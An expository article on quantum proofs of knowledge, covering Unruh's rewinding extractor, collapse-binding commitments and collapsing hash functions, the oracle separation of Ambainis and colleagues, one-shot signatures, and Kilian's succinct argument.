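Unruh's definition of a quantum proof of knowledge lets the extractor exchange messages with the prover and apply the prover's step U or its inverse U†, but not copy the prover's state. If a protocol satisfies this definition with knowledge error κ, a prover can convince the verifier of a false statement with probability at most κ, because a false statement has no witness to extract.

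What Unruh calls the canonical extractor is the classical one with the snapshot taken out.

1. Run the prover's first step and read the locked boxes.
2. Choose two requests at random.
3. Run the prover's second step on one request and read the response.
4. Run the second step backwards.
5. Run it again on the other request and read that response.
6. If the requests differ and the verifier would accept both responses, compute the cycle.

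Reading the boxes in step 1 does no harm, because the real verifier reads them too and the prover's chance of success already reflects this. Reading the response in step 3 causes the trouble, because step 4 does not undo it.

### Separating "acceptable" from "which one"

To work out how much damage step 3 does, Unruh adds a measurement just before it that reveals only whether the verifier would accept the response. This doesn't affect the result, since the full reading that follows would reveal the same bit. But it separates the damage into two parts, one from learning that the response is acceptable and one from learning which acceptable response it is.

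If there is only one acceptable response, the second part vanishes, because once the extra measurement has returned "yes", the message register contains only that response and reading it changes nothing. Unruh calls this property strict soundness, meaning that the verifier accepts at most one response for each first message and challenge. The response can be as long as the special soundness computation requires, and measuring it still does little damage because the first message and the challenge already determine it.

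Many protocols lack this property. In the graph isomorphism example, two different renumberings turn the graph with lines 1–2 and 1–3 into the graph with lines 2–3 and 1–3, because the two end points are interchangeable. Blum's protocol also lacks the property when a graph has several Hamiltonian cycles. A complete graph on four points has three such cycles, and a dishonest prover could answer with a superposition of them.

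Unruh's version therefore makes the prover commit to the cycle as well as to the renumbering and the lines. This is not enough, because a response also contains the opening information for the commitments, the keys to the boxes, and the response is not unique if two keys open the same box. So Unruh also requires a strictly binding commitment scheme, in which different pairs of key and content always produce different commitments.

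### Two successes in a row

It remains to bound the damage from the yes-or-no measurement. For each challenge c, let P_c be the operation that runs the prover's second step on c, keeps only the part of the state the verifier would accept, and runs the step backwards. P_c is a projector, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Let |Φ⟩ be the prover's state after the first message. The prover's success probability e is then the average of ‖P_c|Φ⟩‖² over all challenges, and the probability F that it succeeds on two random challenges in a row is the average of ‖P_c′P_c|Φ⟩‖². If A is the average of all the P_c, then

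e³ = ⟨Φ|A|Φ⟩³ ≤ ⟨Φ|A³|Φ⟩ ≤ F.

The first inequality holds because ⟨Φ|A|Φ⟩ is a weighted mean of the eigenvalues of A, which are all nonnegative, and the cube of a mean of nonnegative numbers is at most the mean of their cubes. To prove the second, we expand A³ as an average over three challenges. If we fix the middle challenge c′, averaging over the other two gives the squared length of the average over c of the vectors P_c′P_c|Φ⟩. This is at most the average of their squared lengths, and averaging that over c′ gives F.

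The prover therefore succeeds twice in a row with probability at least e³, compared with e² for a classical prover. *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to k successes, with a lower bound of e^(2k−1). Chiesa and colleagues call the general statement Unruh's lemma.

| Success probability e | Successes in a row k | Classical: e^k | Quantum, at least: e^(2k−1) |
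|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

An example that Chiesa and colleagues adapt from Mark Zhandry shows that a better proof could not improve the exponent. The prover starts in the state |0⟩, and for each challenge r, P_r projects onto the state √e|0⟩ + √(1−e)|r⟩. The prover passes the first challenge with probability e, which leaves it in that challenge's state. The states for two different challenges have inner product e, so the prover then passes a different challenge with probability only e². For e = 0.5, the chance of passing drops from 0.5 to 0.25 after one success, so the probability of two successes is 0.125. When there are so many challenges that repeats hardly ever occur, this prover meets the bound exactly for every k.

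### What the exponent costs

As in the classical calculation, repeated challenges have to be subtracted. With C challenges they account for e/C of the probability, because a prover that has just passed a challenge will certainly pass it again. The extractor therefore finds the witness with probability at least

e³ − e/C = e(e² − 1/C).

This is positive only if e exceeds 1/√C. So the theorem gives a knowledge error of 1/√C instead of the classical 1/C, and no guarantee for provers that succeed with a probability between 1/C and 1/√C.

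For Blum's protocol, C is 2, and the knowledge error rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. As in the classical case, running the protocol n times in sequence reduces the error from κ to κ^n, so an error of 2^−80 takes 160 repetitions instead of 80. A protocol that gets its security from one large challenge set needs a 160-bit challenge instead of an 80-bit one, but no additional messages.

The figure of 160 rounds comes from the general theorem, which is too pessimistic for two challenges. Unruh lists an improved bound for this case among the changes in a 2015 revision of the paper. Shi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge*, derive a bound of this kind and credit Unruh with a similar one. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability e above 1/2, and the extractor asks both challenges in random order, both answers are valid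 with probability at least 2(e − 1/2)². When e is 70 percent, this bound gives 8 percent, while the general theorem gives no positive bound. The improved bound lowers the knowledge error to 1/2, as in the classical case, so 80 rounds are enough.

Shi and colleagues study a variant of the Hamiltonian cycle proof with two provers placed too far apart to signal each other in time, and there too they obtain a knowledge error of 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Chiesa and colleagues later used a different method to reduce the error to about 1/C for larger challenge sets.

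The loss in the extractor's success rate is harder to dismiss. If a prover convinces the verifier one time in a hundred, and C is large, the classical extractor succeeds about once in ten thousand attempts. The quantum bound guarantees only one success in a million attempts. Both rates are polynomially related to the prover's success rate, which is all Unruh's definition requires, but a designer who derives key sizes from the proof has to allow for the difference. Protocol designers still use the cubic bound. For example, the extractor in *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) succeeds with probability of order ε³ against a prover that succeeds with probability ε.

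### When a second opening exists but nobody can find it

A strictly binding commitment must be at least as long as its content, because different contents must give different commitments. It also cannot hide the content from someone with unlimited computing power, who could try every possibility. Unruh's 2012 construction needed one-to-one functions that a quantum computer cannot invert. Unruh knew of no candidates at the time, but the 2015 revision added some.

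Most practical commitments are only computationally binding. The same commitment has openings to different messages, but no efficient algorithm can find openings to two different messages. For example, someone can commit to a message by hashing it with random bits. The hash is short, so many different messages could have produced it.

Computational binding is too weak a guarantee for an extractor. A quantum prover that holds a superposition of many valid openings never obtains two of them, so it doesn't break binding, but it may be unable to answer again after the first measurement. Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh showed, using a specially built oracle, that a quantum sender can sometimes open a computationally binding commitment to any message it chooses, but only once. A classical sender with this ability could break binding by returning to the same snapshot and opening the commitment to a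 second message.

In 2016, Unruh proposed a stronger definition, which *Collapse-binding quantum commitments without random oracles* summarises as a game between an adversary and a challenger.

1. The adversary sends an ordinary, classical commitment c, together with a quantum register of messages and another of matching opening information. Every combination in the superposition must be a valid opening of c.
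2. The challenger either measures the message register or leaves it alone.
3. The adversary gets the registers back and guesses which of the two happened.

A commitment scheme is collapse-binding if every efficient quantum adversary gives the same guess with almost the same probability whether or not the message register is measured. The definition lets the register hold a superposition of messages, as long as no efficient adversary can distinguish it from a single message. Requiring a single message would rule out every commitment that hides its content perfectly, because a sender can run the commitment algorithm on a superposition of all messages and measure only the commitment c. Since c contains no information about the message, the superposition survives.

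The sender then also cannot change its mind in the ordinary sense. Suppose a sender learns which bit to reveal only after committing, and can reveal either bit on request with probability 0.6. With an ideal commitment, the probabilities for the two bits would add up to at most 1. If the sender is an ordinary computer, rewinding it produces both openings with probability at least 0.2, which breaks the binding property. Unruh found that the known quantum rewinding techniques did not seem to extend this proof to quantum senders. He instead ran the two openings in superposition, with an extra qubit controlling which one takes place. Measuring the revealed bit disturbs the extra qubit more than leaving the bit unmeasured, so a sender whose probabilities add up to more than 1 could also win the game.

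### Replacing strict soundness

To use these commitments in an extractor, Unruh has the prover compute its response to every possible challenge and commit to these responses in its first message. When the challenge arrives, the prover opens the corresponding commitment. Blum's protocol has two possible challenges, so the prover makes two additional commitments, one to each response.

The extractor first measures whether the opening is valid and the response acceptable. Then it reads the response, but not the opening information. With strict soundness, reading the response would not have changed the state. Without it, the reading may change the state a great deal, but no efficient procedure can detect the change. The rest of the extraction is an efficient procedure that runs the prover backwards, asks the other challenge and checks the second answer. If reading the first response made a second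 success noticeably less likely, the prover and the extractor together would be a winning adversary in the game above. The probability of extraction therefore stays at e(e² − 1/C), minus a negligible amount.

Since the game covers only efficient adversaries, the result is an argument of knowledge rather than a proof of knowledge, but the commitments can be short and can hide their contents even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. This tradeoff is often preferable because a prover has to cheat while the protocol is running, whereas a verifier can keep the messages and attack them decades later. The main limitation is that committing to every response is feasible only if there are few challenges, so the protocol still needs many repetitions to make its knowledge error small.

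Don and colleagues remove the need for extra commitments. They apply the distinguishing game to the verifier's own check, with the prover's response in place of the message. If an efficient prover cannot tell whether its accepted response was measured, and a fixed number of transcripts yields the witness, the extractor works on the unmodified protocol.

One example is ZKBoo, in which a prover demonstrates knowledge of a secret key by simulating three parties who jointly compute the public key from it. The prover commits to a record of what each party saw, then opens the two records the verifier chooses. An extractor needs three transcripts, so the relevant bound is e⁵. Because the responses consist only of openings, using a suitable hash function for the commitments is enough to make them safe to read.

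Collapse-binding is also the weakest property that suffices in general. *On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments* gives a commit-and-open protocol that is secure against quantum attackers if and only if the commitment scheme is collapse-binding.

### Which hash functions are collapsing

The corresponding property of a hash function is called collapsing. In the game that defines it, the adversary sends a hash value and a superposition of inputs that all hash to it, then must tell whether the challenger measured the inputs. In the version in *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026), the challenger checks the inputs itself by computing the hash in superposition and measuring only whether the result equals the adversary's value.

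A collapsing function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same hash value. Anyone who found such a pair, x₀ and x₁, could send the challenger the equal superposition (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2 and later test whether it was still intact. The test always succeeds if the challenger left the state alone, but only half the time if the challenger measured it. Some collision-resistant functions are not collapsing, although Don and colleagues noted in 2019 that the known examples were very artificial.

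Unruh proved that a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query in superposition, is collapsing. An adversary that makes q queries to a function with N possible outputs gains an advantage of order √(q³/N). For a 256-bit output and 2^60 queries, that is about 2^−38.

A construction without random oracles followed in the same year. It uses lossy functions, whose public keys come in two kinds that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. With an injective key, different inputs have different outputs. The adversary's register can then contain only one input, so measuring it changes nothing and the function is collapsing. With a lossy key, huge numbers of inputs share each output. The function must still be collapsing, because an adversary that could detect the measurement could also distinguish the two kinds of key.

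This function's outputs are longer than its inputs, so it is not yet a usable hash function. But with a lossy key, only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs occur, and a second, very simple hash function can shorten those without mapping any two to the same value. The composition of two collapsing functions is collapsing. Suitable lossy functions exist if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, which much of post-quantum cryptography already assumes.

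The hash functions in everyday use do not work like this, and the known results about them are conditional. SHA-2 uses the Merkle–Damgård construction, which cuts a message into blocks and feeds them one after another into a small compression function. Unruh proved that if the compression function is collapsing, the whole hash function is too. Nobody has proved that SHA-2's compression function is collapsing, so *A Review of Quantum and Hybrid Quantum / Classical Blockchain Protocols* (2019) goes too far when it concludes from Unruh's result that SHA-2 is collapsing. The same review reports a similar conditional result by Czajkowski and colleagues for the sponge construction, on which SHA-3 is based.

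A sponge mixes each block of the message into part of its internal state and then scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation. Anyone can compute this permutation and its inverse, which made quantum attacks hard to analyse. Earlier proofs replaced the permutation with a random function or covered only a single round. *The Sponge is Quantum Indifferentiable* (Alagic, Carolan and colleagues, 2025) proved that with an ideal random permutation, an efficient quantum attacker cannot distinguish the sponge from a random oracle, even with access to the permutation and its inverse. This result and Unruh's theorem about random oracles together imply that such a sponge is collapsing.

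Alagic and colleagues describe their bound as loose. Their bound on an attacker's advantage after q queries grows roughly as the fourth root of q⁹/2^m, where m is the length in bits of the smaller of the two parts of the internal state. For SHA3-256, m is 512, so the bound gives no guarantee beyond about 2^57 queries. SHA-3 uses a specific public permutation, not a random one, so its collapsing property remains an assumption, as does its collision resistance.

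## Provers that can answer once but not twice

Unlike classical extractors, Unruh's need either strict soundness or responses that one can read without an efficient prover noticing. In 2014 Ambainis and colleagues showed that better proof techniques of the usual kind could not remove this requirement. They built a setting in which a quantum prover convinces the verifier almost every time, although nobody can efficiently compute a witness from what the prover has.

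### A superposition of accepting transcripts

Under special soundness, anyone with accepted responses to two different challenges for the same commitment can compute the witness. A prover that cheats without knowing the witness must therefore be able to answer whichever challenge arrives, but not two different challenges for the same commitment. Classical data cannot give it this ability, because anyone could copy the data and use it twice.

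Ambainis and colleagues give the prover a quantum state |Ψ⟩, the equal superposition of all pairs in S. Measuring |Ψ⟩ produces a random pair, usually with the wrong challenge, so the state alone is no more useful than one random pair. They therefore add an operation F that flips the sign of |Ψ⟩ and leaves every state orthogonal to |Ψ⟩ unchanged. The prover can apply F any number of times, but only as a black box. With F, the prover can use the pick-one trick, a variant of Grover's algorithm (the standard quantum search method), to search S for a pair with the right challenge.

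Suppose there are four challenges with equally many acceptable responses each, and the verifier asks challenge 3. Let |good⟩ be the even superposition of the pairs in S with challenge 3, and |bad⟩ that of the others. A quarter of the pairs match, so

|Ψ⟩ = ½|good⟩ + (√3/2)|bad⟩.

1. The prover flips the sign of every pair whose challenge is 3. This needs no special ability, because the challenge is part of the pair. The state becomes −½|good⟩ + (√3/2)|bad⟩.
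2. The prover applies F, which subtracts |Ψ⟩ multiplied by twice its overlap with the current state. The overlap is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, so F subtracts |Ψ⟩ exactly once, which leaves −|good⟩.

The minus sign has no effect on measurements. The prover now measures a pair with challenge 3 with certainty and sends the response.

If a smaller fraction δ of the pairs match, the search takes about 0.8/√δ steps. With 1,024 challenges, a 25-step search succeeds with probability above 99.9 percent. With 2^80 challenges, the search would take about 2^40 steps, so the attack needs a small challenge set. Repeating the protocol many times in parallel does not help the verifier, because the prover can search separately for each repetition.

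Grover's algorithm normally starts over after a failed search, but this prover has only one copy of |Ψ⟩. Ambainis and colleagues therefore choose the final measurement so that a failed search leaves the prover a state it can search from again.

### Why a second transcript stays out of reach

After a successful search, the prover measures one pair x, which destroys the superposition. If S has k pairs, the overlap between x and |Ψ⟩ is 1/√k. Applying F to x therefore changes almost nothing, and turning x back into |Ψ⟩ takes on the order of √k steps. For k = 2^100, that is about 2^50 steps.

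With strict soundness, S would have only four pairs in the example with four challenges, and |good⟩ would be a single pair. Reading that pair would not change the state, so the prover could recover |Ψ⟩ by running the two steps above backwards. The attack therefore does not contradict Unruh's theorem.

The prover could also ignore |Ψ⟩ and search all possible pairs for another one that the verifier accepts. If there are N possible pairs, this takes about √(N/k) steps. Ambainis and colleagues prove that no strategy does fundamentally better than these two, because any algorithm that finds two pairs with constant probability must use F and the verifier's check at least on the order of √k or √(N/k) times, whichever is smaller. In their construction, the number of acceptable responses to each challenge is about the cube root of the number of possible responses. With 300-bit responses, √k is at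 least 2^50 and √(N/k) is about 2^100.

The proof treats the list of members of S as a separate quantum register and divides its possible states by whether the algorithm knows zero, one or two elements of S. An algorithm that holds |Ψ⟩ starts in the "one" part, and each use of F or of the check moves only a tiny fraction of the state into the "two" part. The main difficulty is calculating that fraction, which requires the representation theory of the group of permutations of the transcripts.

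The prover gets |Ψ⟩ from a device that returns a superposition over all commitments, each paired with its own state |Ψ⟩. When the prover measures the commitment, it gets a random one with the matching state. Two copies of the same state would spoil the construction, since the prover could measure both. If there are 2^100 commitments, it would take about 2^50 requests to get the same commitment twice.

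### What falls and what survives

In this setting, the cheating prover almost always convinces the verifier. Any efficient extractor finds the witness with only negligible probability, even if it receives the prover's final state and can use all the same operations. The protocol is still a proof of knowledge against ordinary provers because it has special soundness.

This attack does not convince the verifier of a false statement, however. If a statement has no witness, special soundness implies that no commitment has acceptable responses to two different challenges, so even a prover with unlimited power passes at most one challenge in four. Special soundness may instead hold only computationally, meaning that pairs of transcripts that yield no witness exist but nobody can efficiently find them. In that case, the same attack convinces the verifier of a false statement.

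Making it difficult, rather than impossible, to find two responses to one challenge doesn't help either. Ambainis and colleagues give their protocol this property by having the prover commit to all its responses in advance, and then show how to cheat with the commitments too. To commit to a bit, the honest sender gets a random element x of a random set S, XORs the bit with one bit of x, and publishes the result with the name of the set. It opens the commitment by revealing x. A cheating sender publishes a random bit and keeps the state |Ψ⟩ for that set. About half the elements of S open the published bit as 0 and the rest as 1, so the sender can later use the state to search for an element that gives the value it needs. It can do the same for every bit of a long message. The commitment is still computationally binding in the usual sense, because nobody can find two openings.

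The attack also works against two constructions that remove the verifier from the conversation, because the search is the same wherever the challenge comes from. One is the Fiat–Shamir construction, in which the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing its commitment.

Marc Fischlin's construction is also vulnerable, which is more surprising because its classical security proof does not use rewinding. The prover must find accepting transcripts with small hash values, so an ordinary prover has to hash several transcripts for the same commitment. The extractor reads two of them from the list of hash queries. A quantum prover can instead search S in superposition for a transcript whose hash value is zero. The extractor then has no list of queries to read, and the prover produces only one transcript.

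The table gives the position in 2014, relative to the special operations that the attack uses.

| Construction | Falls | Survives | Open in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-protocol with special soundness | proof of knowledge | proof that the statement is true | |
| Sigma-protocol with computational special soundness | both | | |
| Sigma-protocol with special and strict soundness | | both | |
| Fiat–Shamir or Fischlin, from special soundness | proof of knowledge | | proof that the statement is true |
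| Fiat–Shamir or Fischlin, from computational special soundness | both | | |
| Fiat–Shamir or Fischlin, from special and strict soundness | | | both |
| Computationally binding commitment | the sender's inability to choose the message later | the sender's inability to find two openings | |

Don and colleagues later proved Fiat–Shamir secure for many protocols. Ambainis and colleagues conjectured that their attack on Fischlin's construction works even with strict soundness.

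### What an oracle separation shows

F and the other special operations are oracles, black boxes that everyone can use, including the honest parties and the extractor. Nobody has supplied programs for them. A result showing that two notions differ when such boxes are available is called an oracle separation. Here the two notions are security against classical provers and security against quantum provers.

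An oracle separation rules out proofs that would remain valid if everyone gained access to an additional black box. Most security proofs are of this type, including Watrous's and Unruh's rewinding proofs. No such proof can show that special soundness alone makes a sigma-protocol a quantum proof of knowledge, because that conclusion is false when everyone has access to the oracles.

It does not show that any protocol in use is insecure. The graph isomorphism protocol, for example, lacks strict soundness but may still be a quantum proof of knowledge for reasons specific to graphs. Ambainis and colleagues observe that the known proofs that avoid this limitation tend to need specially designed, more complicated protocols, and they take this as possible evidence that the simple protocols have no proof at all. This evidence is weak because it concerns only the proofs found so far.

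All the oracles in the 2014 construction are reversible. This matters because any quantum circuit can run backwards, so an oracle that made measurements or random choices would describe a world in which quantum computers work differently.

F is a *quantum* oracle, which acts on quantum states in a way that no ordinary function describes. A *classical* oracle computes an ordinary function, although a quantum computer may query it in superposition. The difference matters when replacing the oracle with a real program, because a classical oracle can at least be written as ordinary code and then obfuscated. As a possible start, Ambainis and colleagues suggested that a proposal by Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano might let a program apply F without revealing S if S is a linear subspace.

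### A hash function that resists collisions but does not collapse

For a decade it remained possible that, without oracles, every collision-resistant hash function is also collapsing (meaning that an efficient party cannot detect a measurement of the hashed input). Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) ruled this out in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* under two main assumptions. The first is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and withstands even attacks that run for somewhat more than polynomial time. This obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs of equal size and identical behaviour a scrambled program came from. The second is that Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors, is hard.

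Their hash function applies a secret permutation to the input x and outputs y, the first part of the result. For each y, the inputs that hash to y correspond to the points of a different random, secret coset (a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector). Everyone receives three programs.

- P takes x and returns y together with the point u of the coset that corresponds to x.
- P⁻¹ takes y and u and returns x, or an error if u is not in the coset.
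- D takes y and a vector v and reports whether v is orthogonal to the subspace behind the coset.

With these programs, a tester can detect whether someone has measured x. The tester starts with a superposition of all inputs that hash to y, uses P to compute the corresponding points u, and uses P⁻¹ to erase x. Without the erasure, x would remain entangled with u and the test would fail. The tester then applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit of u and runs D on the result.

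The two-point coset {01, 10} of the subspace {00, 11} shows why this works. The Hadamard gates turn (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2. Both 00 and 11 are orthogonal to the subspace modulo 2, so D always accepts. If measuring the state has already given 01, the Hadamard gates produce all four strings with equal probability, and D accepts only half the time. For a subspace of dimension 20, a measured state passes about once in a million tries.

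The hard part is proving that the programs do not help anyone find two inputs with the same hash. Shmueli and Zhandry prove this without any assumptions when the programs are classical oracles. They first enlarge the set of vectors that D accepts, a change an attacker cannot detect, and show that the attacker could simulate the enlarged D without access to it. They then hide a collection of random functions in the remaining programs, each of which sends exactly two inputs to every output. A collision in the hash function would give a collision in one of these random functions, and such collisions are known to be hard to find.

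To replace the oracles with obfuscated programs, they also had to obfuscate a pseudorandom permutation, which apparently nobody had done with a security proof. They designed one whose key can be altered so that it also rearranges the outputs in a chosen way, and the altered key doesn't reveal the change. In the proof, they can then insert two-to-one functions built from Learning with Errors.

The same construction gives commitments that are computationally binding but not collapse-binding. With such commitments, the commit-and-open protocol from Dall'Agnol and Spooner's *On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments* is classically sound, but a quantum prover can break it without any oracle. Everyday hash functions do not come with programs like P, P⁻¹ and D, so the result is no evidence against SHA-2 or SHA-3. But a proof that SHA-3 is collapsing will have to use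 a property of SHA-3 other than collision resistance.

### One-shot signatures

The cheating sender who publishes a commitment and later opens it to any one message effectively has a signing key that works once. In 2020, Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Mark Zhandry proposed putting this ability to use in one-shot signatures. Anyone can generate a classical public key together with a quantum signing key. The signing key can sign any one message, but nobody, including the person who generated it, can produce valid signatures on two messages for the same public key. This is impossible on an ordinary computer, because the key's owner could save a copy before signing and use it to sign a second message.

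*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alice can use such a scheme to let Bob sign a single message in her name. Bob generates a one-shot key pair and sends Alice the public key. She signs it with an ordinary signature, and Bob then signs his message. Only Bob needs a quantum computer, and all communication between them is classical.

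Quantum money can work in much the same way. A coin is a one-shot signing key whose public key the issuer has signed. Alice pays Bob by using her coin's key to sign a public key that he has just generated. Signing uses up her coin, and she can send the signature over an ordinary channel.

Amos and colleagues noted that the oracles of 2014 already give one-shot signatures, but these were quantum oracles, which nobody knew how to replace with programs. In 2020 they therefore proposed a scheme that uses a classical oracle, along with a security proof. The proof had a fatal error, and they retracted it. Shmueli and Zhandry argue that its method was unlikely to work anyway. It used a technique for proving that collisions are hard to find that is known to give only weak bounds whenever a short piece of evidence settles the question, as two colliding inputs do. They note that this barrier strictly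 concerns deciding whether a function has collisions, not finding one. Nobody has found an attack on the 2020 scheme, but until 2025 nobody had proved that one-shot signatures exist even relative to a classical oracle.

A collision-resistant hash function that is not collapsing can be used to build one-shot signatures. The signer prepares a superposition of inputs, measures the hash y and publishes it as the public key. A signature on the bit b is an input that hashes to y and starts with b, so signatures on both bits would form a collision. To sign b, the signer measures the first bit of the input. If the result is not b, the signer applies a test that detects measurements, which exists because the hash function is not collapsing. A test that detects the measurement of the first bit must also disturb that bit, so it moves part of the state back towards inputs that start with b.

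Dall'Agnol and Spooner turned this idea into a general proof. In *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025) noticed a gap in its application to the 2025 hash function. The general proof requires a test that detects a measurement of one specific bit, but Shmueli and Zhandry had shown only how to detect a measurement of the whole input. Huang and Vaikuntanathan proved that the same test also detects a measurement of the first bit.

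In the other direction, a one-shot signature scheme gives a commitment that is binding but not collapse-binding. The public key serves as the commitment, and a signature on a message opens it. The sender can sign a superposition of two messages and later run the signing algorithm backwards to check whether anyone has measured which one it signed. This argument does not produce a hash function. Huang and Vaikuntanathan list non-collapsing hash functions among the immediate consequences of one-shot signatures, but Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) state in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* that this implication is not known.

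### Smaller keys and simpler signing

The first scheme with a proof signs long messages one bit at a time, with a separate quantum state for each bit. In October 2025, Huang and Vaikuntanathan simplified it by taking the signature from the coset instead of the hash function's inputs. The signing key is the uniform superposition of all points in the coset for y, and a signature on the bit b is a point that starts with b. They choose the cosets so that exactly half the points in each start with 0 and half with 1.

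An ordinary Grover step gains nothing when half the elements match. Huang and Vaikuntanathan multiply by the imaginary unit i where the ordinary step flips a sign. Let |s₀⟩ and |s₁⟩ be the superpositions of all signatures on 0 and on 1, so that the key is (|s₀⟩ + |s₁⟩)/√2. To sign a 1, the signer multiplies the |s₁⟩ part by i, which gives

(|s₀⟩ + i|s₁⟩)/√2 = ((1 + i)/2) · (|s₀⟩ + |s₁⟩)/√2 + ((1 − i)/2) · (|s₀⟩ − |s₁⟩)/√2.

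It then uses D to multiply the component along the original key by i. The first coefficient becomes −(1 − i)/2, the negative of the second, so the |s₀⟩ parts cancel and only |s₁⟩ remains. Measuring this state gives a valid signature with certainty.

Fixing the first bit of a coset leaves a smaller coset, so with a slightly extended version of D the signer can repeat the step for each later bit. One quantum state can therefore sign a whole message. Signing never fails, and *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) uses this property because its protocol needs signatures that work even if someone chooses the message after the keys exist. The usual definition of correctness does not guarantee this.

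In November 2025, Shmueli and Zhandry reduced the size of the key further and made signing parallel. Their signer measures as many bits of the key as the message has, and about half of them match the message. It leaves those alone, restores the others to a superposition and measures them again. After three rounds, about seven eighths of the bits match. The signer signs an error-correcting encoding of the message, so the verifier can tolerate mismatches in up to a sixth of the bits. The signer can restore some of the bits because the rest of the state is still unmeasured. Once it has measured the whole state, it has a single point of the coset and can't restore any more bits.

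The table compares the number of qubits in the signing key, up to constant factors. At security parameter λ, the best attack takes about 2^λ steps.

| Scheme | With classical oracles | With obfuscated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and Zhandry, July 2025 | λ³ or λ⁴ (disputed) | λ⁴, according to Huang and Vaikuntanathan |
| Huang and Vaikuntanathan, October 2025 | λ² | λ² (disputed) |
| Shmueli and Zhandry, November 2025 | λ | λ², or about λ with further assumptions |

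For λ = 128, the oracle version of the October scheme has a key of 263,296 qubits. A secure key must be at least of order λ, because an attacker can find a smaller one by exhaustive search.

The disputes are about how to count qubits. Shmueli and Zhandry say that their first scheme signs directly and needs λ³ qubits, and that the figure of λ⁴ applies only if one uses Dall'Agnol and Spooner's general proof. They also reject the October paper's figure for obfuscated programs. Its proof covers polynomial-time attacks, but a key size in terms of λ is meaningful only if the scheme withstands attacks of about 2^λ steps. By their calculation, adapting the proof to such attacks increases the key to λ⁴ qubits. Their own figure of λ² also depends on an assumption, that Learning with Errors is about as hard as the best known attacks allow. The two pairs have since combined their work in *Uncloneable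 Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which offers one scheme that never fails and another with parallel signing.

Muraleedharan and colleagues, at the companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, designed explicit quantum circuits for such a scheme, but left out the obfuscation because they think it still takes too many resources. For λ = 128, their signing key needs 32,896 qubits plus one for each bit of the message. They chose these parameters to stop the most likely attacks, and they are smaller than the full security proof requires.

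They also left out the secret permutation to save gates. Without it, an attacker who knows a public key can generate a second copy of its signing key. Obfuscating more of the key-generation circuit prevents this attack, but an attacker can still feed two entangled registers into two runs and get two signing keys for the same public key. They suggest adding a step that changes the circuit's behaviour on every input except the intended one.

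## Kilian's succinct argument: repairing the prover's state between questions

An extractor can recover the witness in Blum's protocol from two answers. In Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol it may need millions, because each answer contains only a tiny part of a very long proof. Unruh's extractor cannot collect that many from a quantum prover. In 2021 Chiesa and colleagues showed how to repair the prover's state after each question, so that an extractor can collect as many answers as it needs.

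### A long proof behind a short hash

A succinct argument convinces a verifier with less communication than sending the witness would take. Kilian's argument starts from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer form of an ordinary proof in which errors show up almost everywhere. If the statement is false, a verifier who reads a few random positions will probably find an error.

The prover can't just send the contents of those positions, because it could make them up after learning which ones the verifier wants. So it first commits to the whole proof with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes pairs of neighbouring pieces of the proof, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. To open one position, it sends the content and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root.

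1. The verifier chooses a hash function and sends it.
2. The prover writes the long proof and sends the root of its hash tree.
3. The verifier sends random coins, which determine the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover opens those positions.

For a proof of 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes, each opening contains about 30 hashes. With 32-byte hashes and 100 positions, the last message is about 96 kilobytes.

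The classical extractor takes a snapshot of the prover just after it has sent the root. It repeatedly restarts the prover from this snapshot with a new random challenge and copies the opened positions into a table. Two different values for the same position would give a collision in the hash function, so the answers are consistent. Eventually the table contains a string that would convince the PCP verifier reasonably often. No such string exists for a false statement, so an efficient prover can't convince the verifier of one.

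In this example, the extractor needs more than ten million transcripts just to see every bit once. Chiesa and colleagues use 6ℓ·log(2|Σ|) transcripts for a proof of ℓ symbols from an alphabet Σ, or 12 per bit for a binary proof if the logarithm is to base 2. A counting argument shows why the number grows with the length of the proof. Call a string "bad" if it convinces the PCP verifier at most half as often as the prover does. If the prover has answered a challenge correctly, a fixed bad string passes it with probability at most 1/2, and it passes k such challenges with probability at most 2^−k. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so k has to exceed ℓ to make it unlikely that any bad string has passed by luck.

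### Why asking more often doesn't help

If a prover answers a random question successfully with probability e, Unruh's lemma guarantees only a probability of at least e^(2k−1) that it succeeds k times in a row. For e = 1/2 and 1,000 transcripts, this bound is 2^−1999. A classical extractor would need about 2,000 runs to collect the same number of transcripts.

The comparison is a little unfair, since an ordinary prover's chance of passing 1,000 challenges in a row is also tiny. The classical extractor avoids this problem by ignoring failures and continuing. The same approach fails for the quantum prover in Zhandry's example, which starts in |0⟩ and passes challenge r if a measurement finds it in the state √e|0⟩ + √(1−e)|r⟩.

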